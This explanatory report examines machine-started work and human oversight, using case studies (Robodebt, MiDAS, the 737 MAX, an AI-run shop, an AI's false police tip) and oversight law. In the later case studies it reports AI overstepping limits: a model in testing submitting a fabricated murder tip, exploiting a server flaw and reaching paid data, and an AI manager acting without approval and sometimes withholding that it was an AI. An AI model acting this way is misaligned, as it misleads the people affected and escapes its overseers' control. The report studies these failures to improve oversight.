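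Memory also limits what people report. At the start of that survey, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. Scenarios help people remember, but they may also lead some people to report a failure when they had experienced only a similar one.

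People cannot report an error they never noticed, even when prompted. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who considered it plausible but had not experienced it. However, anyone who had encountered the failure without noticing it would have been counted as not having experienced it, so the ratings probably overstate how easy failures are to notice. Similarly, an invoice manager asked how many wrong demands get through can count only the ones that came to light, perhaps because a supplier complained.

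## Case reports of machine-started work that went wrong

Some wrong decisions come to light because they do enough harm that a court or public inquiry investigates them. Investigators can demand emails, flight recordings and legal advice that surveys and usage logs don't contain. Companies sometimes publish reports on their own failures, but they choose what to include. This section compares five cases, involving two benefit agencies, an airliner, a shop and a police website, by what started the task, what people were supposed to do, what they could see and change, and how long the error lasted.

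### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019 and demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments. Software compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had reported to the welfare agency. A mismatch triggered a letter. If the recipient didn't supply better information, the software spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

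A simplified example shows how this could create a debt that the person did not owe. Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Someone earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses the job and claims the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Their earnings for the year are $16,900.

| While the person was out of work | What happened | What averaging assumed |
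|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $16,900 / 26 = $650 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $550 − 0.5 × ($650 − $150) = $300 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $550 | $550 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $250 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $3,250 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But someone who earned $650 in every fortnight of the year, and hid it while on the benefit, would have the same yearly income and a real debt of $3,250. Even a careful reviewer could not tell these two people apart using the tax record alone, and would need payslips or bank statements.

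Before Robodebt, staff looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for records. The new system cut out most of that work, and by late 2016 it was producing around 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to catch the errors, which could mean finding payslips from jobs they had left years before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found in 2017 that the first letters didn't include the phone number of the team handling the cases.

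Robodebt worked like a veto window, because the debt went ahead unless the person accused of owing it objected. In practice, recipients had to disprove the debt, although the law required the government to establish that it existed. Many recipients did not understand what they had to disprove.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and that the proposal ministers received the next year did not mention this problem. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

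Other people saw the error long before the scheme ended. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an averaged figure could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the ruling corrected one person's debt without changing the software. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was conceding a test case in the Federal Court. The court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. Some of them may well have owed something, but the averaged figures couldn't establish how much.

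### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. Like Robodebt, it compared claimants' reports with employers' records, and it sometimes spread a quarter's pay evenly across the weeks. Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS produced findings that people had lied, not just claims that they had received too much money.

When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer. The questionnaire often went to an online account they no longer had reason to check, because they had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier. If they did not answer, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The state could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times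 the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Failing to answer the questionnaire is very weak evidence of fraud, because someone who has found a new job and never sees it looks the same as someone with something to hide. Many people learned they had been accused only when the state took their tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed its decisions.

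| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

A more widely quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from earlier in the review, when the agency had checked 22,427 automatic findings. In both counts, "wrong" means the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. Some of those claimants may still have received too much money by mistake.

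The second row of the table covers 22,589 findings in which staff had some part, and almost half of those were wrong too. The error rate might be lower than in the first row because staff stopped many false accusations, or because they tended to receive cases with stronger evidence. The review can't distinguish between these explanations because cases weren't assigned at random. It's also unclear whether "some human involvement" means that an employee read the file or just clicked a button. An agency that restored only human review could still have accused thousands of innocent people.

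Claimants sued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. Later that year the state agreed to settle for $20 million. The automatic findings had lasted 22 months, but the agency did not finish its review until August 2017. By then some people had lost homes or gone bankrupt, which a refund could not undo.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second assumption

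The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

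The sensor reading was false on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with such a failure. They were supposed to recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't, counter the movement with switches on the control column, and if necessary cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that they would react within four seconds. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and reached the limit after a little over nine.

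A US House committee that investigated the crashes reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but left out the other warnings that a false reading would set off. The tests therefore measured how well pilots handled a single problem. On the real flights, the crews also had to deal with a control column that shook to warn of a stall and instruments that disagreed about speed and altitude.

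The Lion Air pilots were monitoring a process they had never heard of, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. The captain countered the system more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off.

A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance entry mentioned neither the shaking control column nor the use of the cut-out switches, so the technicians and the next crew didn't learn about either.

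By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The crew did cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. Flight data suggest that they then restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. Some commentators blamed the pilots in both crashes, which fits what researchers call a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person is blamed for a system's failure.

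Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, 22 months after it had entered service. Boeing then changed both the software's trigger and the pilots' training. The revised software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each event, so a single false reading no longer forces the pilots to intervene.

### The shop manager that lost its own rules

In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. The startup gave Luna $100,000 and a company card and told it to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and Fortune (2026) quotes its promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

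Luna also wrote the attendance policy. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days and the worker had no excuse, the policy required a warning by then. Luna let the lateness continue because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, according to an August blog post by Andon Labs quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

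Accounts differ on whether the worker had any warning. The Next Web reports months of progressive warnings and extra training. 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026) also mentions repeated warnings, but adds that Luna at one point told the worker not to worry too much about being late. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

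These accounts are consistent if Luna complained about the lateness but never issued the written warning that its policy required. When people at the lab later asked Luna to review the case, it first suggested a formal warning, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. This supports that reading, because the suggestion would be odd if the worker had already received a formal warning.

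People at the lab prompted Luna, an AI, to deal with a worker's lateness. They told it to search its memory for its own rules and asked it to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a warning, and recommended dismissal only after they gave it further guidance. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation, carried it out and took responsibility for it. Headlines about an AI firing a human therefore overstate Luna's initiative. The lab openly calls the dismissal "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

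The lab may have strongly influenced even the recommendation. It could easily steer a language model towards dismissal by asking whether someone is still a good fit and offering more guidance when the model recommends a warning. The lab could test this by giving Luna the same attendance records and policy many times, with neutral wording and no follow-up, and counting how often it recommends dismissal.

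Luna showed far more initiative in hiring. It posted the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, describes Luna ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing the staff schedule without prior human approval. The Next Web's view that every important decision followed a human prompt therefore seems too strong, unless the original instruction to open a shop counts as a prompt for everything after it. However, a post in the agent's voice is poor evidence of what the agent did, and a reader had asked for logs.

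The workers could see problems in the shop but had little power to fix them. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. Some of the dismissed worker's colleagues called working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

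In this case, the machine's error was failing to start a task. The Star puts the delay at weeks and The Next Web at months. The shop opened in April and the dismissal came in July, so the delay can't have been much more than three months. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. A counter in the scheduling software could have flagged the third late arrival without relying on Luna's memory. When a rule is already written down, a fixed threshold is a more dependable trigger than a model's judgement.

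### A false tip on a police website

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police what appeared to be a person's tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message as saying "I recall seeing someone matching the description", but the page about the murder contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the message also asked the police to get in touch, although the model had left the name and contact fields empty.

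People at Anthropic had started an automated test in which the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", but nobody asked it for a tip about a murder. The model landed on a page with a form and generated the task of filling it in. In that narrow sense, it took more initiative than Luna did in the dismissal.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it concedes that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of. Allowing only specific actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have stopped the model at the form, though it would also have ruled out many harmless tasks that the test might have needed.

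The incident is one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, or accessed data that required payment. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence doesn't explain the false tip well, because the model faced no obstacle. Anthropic's separate comment on the tip, that the model was apparently just producing example content, is more plausible. It is also less reassuring, because it means the model could file a false police report without any conflict between its task and its instructions.

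No person had to approve the submission. The police could have judged the tip, but nothing on the form would have shown that a machine had written it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so no investigator had to make a decision about it. The police haven't explained why it went to spam. Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world impact, which appears to be true of this one, but the company did not control the filter that kept the tip from detectives.

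Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it was made. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They say they didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, though a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8. The error might therefore never have been found if the company hadn't gone back through its records.

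The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also built tools that, according to Bot Mutiny, blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested them. Blocking those cases is a minimum requirement, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

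### Where correction failed

The cases differ greatly in technology and harm. Robodebt's averaging needed only division, while the false tip came from a language model that could write a convincing witness statement. People failed to stop the errors in more similar ways.

| Case | What started the task | Who could have caught the error | What stood in the way | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
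| Robodebt | A mismatch in income records | Recipients | They needed old payslips and couldn't change the averaging rule | More than four years |
| MiDAS | A mismatch in pay or work records | Claimants | Many never saw the questionnaire | 22 months |
| 737 MAX | One sensor reading | Pilots | The first crew didn't know about MCAS, and the second ran out of time | 12 and 6 minutes in the air, 22 months in service |
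| Andon Market | Nothing, though the policy required a warning | People at the lab | No alert told them that a warning was due | Weeks or months |
| False tip | A task the model made up | Anthropic's staff | Nobody had to approve the submission | 72 days until Anthropic found it |

In the two benefit systems, the software treated a lack of response as support for its conclusion. This is much worse than an ordinary veto window, where a manager at least knows that silence means consent. The invoice company would create the same problem if it treated a supplier's failure to answer a demand as proof of an overcharge.

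In some cases, people also corrected one result without changing the system that had started the task. A tribunal cancelled one Australian's debt, but the software went on averaging other people's incomes to calculate theirs. One Lion Air crew counteracted MCAS, but the aircraft flew again the next morning with the same fault. At Alibaba's warehouses, by contrast, researchers used packers' overrides to change the instructions for later packages. A company that wants people to correct its software needs someone who collects their corrections and has the authority to change what triggers the work.

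How long an error lasts does not reliably predict how much harm it does. MCAS killed people within minutes, while the false tip sat in a spam folder for over two months and apparently misled nobody. Fast detection matters most when an action is hard to reverse, but people cannot react fast enough to some actions.

### Why failures can't reveal a failure rate

All five cases came to public attention because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common such failures are.

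The same selection can make a useful safeguard look useless. Suppose 10,000 companies run invoice software, 9,500 with a reviewer and 500 without.

| | With a reviewer | Without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9,500 | 500 |
| Serious failures | 80 | 20 |
| Failure rate | 0.8% | 4% |

In this invented example, companies without a reviewer fail almost five times as often as companies with one. But a person had reviewed the work in 80 of the 100 failures, so someone who looked only at the failures might conclude that reviewers don't help. To see the mistake, they would also have to count the companies that had no failures.

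MiDAS comes closest to providing a rate, because the state reviewed tens of thousands of findings, not just those that reached a court. But the review covered only people the agency had accused, so the 85 percent figure does not measure how much fraud MiDAS missed. It also does not measure how often similar software elsewhere makes false accusations.

Predicting how often an automated system will cause accidents requires assumptions about how people will respond when it fails. In December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The House committee's chairman later said that this estimate assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. If only 90 in 100 did, ten times as many crews would fail, and the estimate would rise to about 150 crashes. At the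 time, the regulator had evidence from two crews, one of which had saved the aircraft.

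## Who answers for work that no person started

Nobody decided to accuse the individual claimants whom MiDAS wrongly flagged for fraud, or to push down the noses of the 737 MAX aircraft that crashed, so people had to settle afterwards who should be held responsible. The state of Michigan paid compensation for the false fraud findings, while some commentators blamed the pilots for the crashes.

Answering for something can mean deserving blame for it, having to explain it, or having to put it right. A clerk who opens a case and wrongly accuses a supplier may be answerable in all three ways. When software opens the case, these responsibilities can fall to different people.

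### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody is responsible for some machine actions. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible if the operator knows how it behaves and can control it, and its manufacturer responsible if it doesn't behave as described. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that neither has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

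The argument is weak for the invoice software, because someone chose its threshold and could work out which invoices it would flag. It is much stronger when a model's own judgement triggers the work. No one at Anthropic chose to send the police a false tip about a murder, or wrote a rule that implied it.

One reply is that people can be responsible for a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. Dog owners who let their dog loose know it may bite someone, even if they can't predict whom. Anthropic's staff had foreseen enough to forbid the model to log in or buy anything. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, similarly argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can have enough control over the outcome to be responsible for it. Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that a gap in responsibility would come from how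 people choose to assign it, and that they can choose differently.

Courts can also make an organisation pay without finding anyone who foresaw the error. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

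These replies work well for explanation and payment, but less well for blame. If a company's carefully tested agent does something nobody could reasonably have expected, the company can still compensate the victim, though perhaps no one deserves blame. That isn't always a problem, since people accept blameless accidents elsewhere. But Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, warns that people who want somebody to punish may settle on a scapegoat.

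### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the operator nearest an automated system may take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control. This protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

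A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

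Vasquez bore some of the responsibility, because the job was to watch the road. But people at Uber had designed the job to involve watching a machine alone for hours, which decades of research had shown people do badly.

Elish's cases illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is. Blame sometimes moves upwards too, as when the Robodebt royal commission strongly criticised ministers and senior officials. Still, a manager whose name is on 400 approvals a day would be easy to blame for a wrong demand, and the executive who set the caseload might never be mentioned.

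### Green's critique of oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human input. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require of them. The policies may therefore do harm, because agencies and vendors can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who reviews its output.

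Green would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could start only after the public had been able to review this justification and a democratic body had approved it. Under these rules, the officials proposing Robodebt would have had to defend income averaging in public, which would have been difficult given the legal advice they already had.

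The low catch rates in experiments support Green's doubts, but even a weak reviewer can sometimes be worth having. Agencies also make mistakes without algorithms, so the software should be compared with the process it would replace. A private company has no electorate to approve its invoice software, but it could still meet the requirement for evidence by measuring its manager's catch rate before any real demands go out.

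### Why the law puts a person in the loop

Whether oversight works depends on what it is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles a person can have in an automated decision. The person may correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons that make the decision legitimate, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear liability. The person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help people deal with the system.

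These roles need different people and different amounts of time. An official who listens to a benefit claimant may protect the claimant's dignity without catching any errors. A manager who approves every demand without reading it corrects nothing, but can still bear liability and keep a job. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often don't specify which role they have in mind, and so don't provide what it requires. They also warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the Fitts list, in which lawmakers expect a person and a machine together to have the strengths of both, but the pair may have the weaknesses of both.

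The invoice company should therefore decide whether it wants its manager to correct errors or only to slow the software down. To correct errors, the manager needs the contract and enough time. A cap on daily cases would be a cheaper way to slow the software down.

### Sterz's four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions for oversight that aims to reduce risk. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS (2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, draws its definition of human oversight from this paper.

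Here is how the conditions might apply at the invoice company, if it judges the manager by the size of the backlog and the clerk by the money recovered.

| Condition | Manager | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can reject a demand, but can't change the threshold or the number of cases | Can close a case, but can't stop the software from opening another against the same supplier |
| Knowledge | Can open the contract, but has 54 seconds and may not know about a price agreed by phone | Hears the supplier's explanation, but doesn't see colleagues' cases |
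| Self-control | Likely to weaken over hundreds of similar approvals | Probably easier to maintain, because each call is different |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to clear the queue | Wants the supplier to pay |

Neither the clerk nor the manager meets all four conditions. The clerk has the more useful knowledge, while the manager has the authority to stop the demand. The company could give the manager that knowledge by having the clerk phone before the manager decides and attaching the clerk's notes to the case. It could also stop rewarding the clerk for recovering money that the supplier doesn't owe.

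The conditions are useful for diagnosing why oversight fails, but they don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Even a rested, honest manager with the contract open would miss some wrong demands because they are rare.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

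European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The EDPS report lists the belief that human supervision rules out an automated decision as a wrong assumption.

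In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored them. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Without this ruling, the applicant could be left with a lender who can't explain the score and an agency that claims it made no decision.

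The ruling gives no percentage for "strongly", although the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling matters for machine-started work because it extends responsibility to whoever produced the output when a later reviewer merely follows it.

Article 22 doesn't cover most of the invoice company's demands, because it protects people and most suppliers are companies. A self-employed plumber would have a case if a demand had serious enough effects.

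The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft from the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations would follow, so the existing Article 22 remained in force in early December.

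### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit or select job applicants. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable overseers to:

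- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing. Separate confirmation is important because adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's cockpit experiments.

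Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps this wording.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An employer could therefore install a hiring system in November 2027 and remain exempt for years.

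Software that only compares invoices with contracts probably isn't high-risk, but the Act's list includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. If the company's software began assigning difficult suppliers to the clerks who had been most persistent on the phone, that way of allocating work could make it high-risk, even though the demands would not.

### The Platform Work Directive

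The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It applies to systems that make or support decisions about matters such as these workers' assignments, pay and accounts.

Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff for effective oversight. These staff must have competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

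Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of an automated decision and to a contact person who can discuss it. Workers can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if appropriate by changing the system or no longer using it. A similar duty to prevent repeats would have helped in Australia, where income averaging continued after a tribunal cancelled one Robodebt debt.

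Breaches of these articles can lead to fines up to the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The directive assumes the platform runs the automated system. On RentAHuman, the agent that chooses a worker and inspects the evidence may belong to the customer, so the marketplace could argue that it doesn't make those decisions. The directive doesn't cover the invoice clerk either, because an ordinary employer is not a platform.

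### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has the most exact definition of the four. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring, lending and the assignment of work. Technology does so when a business uses its output without human involvement, which requires a reviewer who:

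- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They must then notify people about the technology, explain how they used it and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

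### Would a reflexive approval count?

Suppose a company has trained a manager and given them the power to refuse, but the manager clicks "approve" within three seconds without opening the contract. The table assumes that each law applies.

| Law | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Would the click count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidance | Required | Required | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | Not specified | No |
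| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Required, with training | System must allow correct interpretation | Not specified, though "support" may include it | Unclear |
| Platform Work Directive | Required, including power to override | Required, with training | Worker is entitled to an explanation | Not specified, but the platform needs enough staff | Unclear for account suspensions |
| California's rules | Required | Must know how to interpret the output | Must analyse the output and other relevant information | Not specified | No |

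California's rules and the GDPR guidance both depend on what the reviewer does. The AI Act mainly requires the organisation to put a capable person in a position to intervene. Oversight would be hard to call effective if that person never read anything, but the Act doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch or the minimum time they must spend. The directive's rule on suspensions requires a human decision without defining one, though the platform must also give the worker written reasons.

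None of the four sets a minimum time per case. This is a serious omission because a company could meet every written requirement about authority and training and still make careful review impossible by assigning 400 cases a day. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) similarly finds that both laws fall short on the qualitative aspects of oversight.

The laws also create different incentives. Under the GDPR and California's rules, some or all of the restrictions don't apply to a decision with genuine human involvement, so a company gains by claiming to have it. The AI Act and the directive require oversight, and claiming to have a reviewer doesn't remove the other duties.

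### Evidence on compliance

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted three of the four, all but Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

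The Commission urged the remaining countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until they do, couriers there generally can't enforce the directive's new duties directly against a private platform. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and some of them already have similar rights under the GDPR or national law.

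Courts have occasionally examined whether a human reviewer had a real role. Uber told Dutch courts that employees in its risk team had reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers accused of fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown this review to be much more than symbolic, partly because the company hadn't explained how qualified the employees were. The precedent is encouraging, but the drivers had to sue to get it, so it is little evidence of how most companies behave.

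A New York City law on hiring software shows the risk of letting companies apply a legal definition to themselves. The law requires bias audits of tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't cover their tool because their recruiters had enough discretion. California's definition is more demanding, but businesses there will also make the initial judgment themselves.

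*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes ways a regulator could check oversight, from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. The EDPS's detailed *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers training, logs, appeals, analysis of failures and the authority to override, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The firm warns that a person may be "in the loop" on paper but have little time, information or practical authority.

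The invoice company could meet most of the requirements on such a checklist even if its manager approved everything. Planting errors would expose this within days, so a regulator that has to choose should ask for the share of planted errors the manager catches rather than for training certificates.

### Developer, deployer, reviewer, executor

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude from a review of industry practice that developers, deployers, cloud providers and open source projects share responsibility for managing agents' risks, and that none of them can make agents safe alone. This is true, but all of them can easily use it as an excuse. Duties are clearer if each party is responsible for what it can change.

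| Party | What it can change | What it should answer for | Main legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The triggers available, the review screen, the stop button | Foreseeable faults, and hiding what a reviewer needs to see | AI Act Article 14, product liability |
| Deploying organisation | Whether to use the software, the threshold, the number of cases, staffing | Harm from ordinary use, explaining decisions, correcting the trigger | GDPR, AI Act Article 26, the directive if it is a platform |
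| Reviewer | The decision on one case | Honest records and reasonable care in the time available | Mostly employment contracts and professional rules |
| Executor | How to carry out the task, and whether to report a problem | Their own conduct, and passing on facts that contradict the case | Ordinary law, while the directive gives platform workers rights |

New EU rules on product liability, which member states must adopt into national law by December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to property or lost data without proving that the developer was careless. But these rules wouldn't help a supplier that lost only money or goodwill because of a wrong demand.

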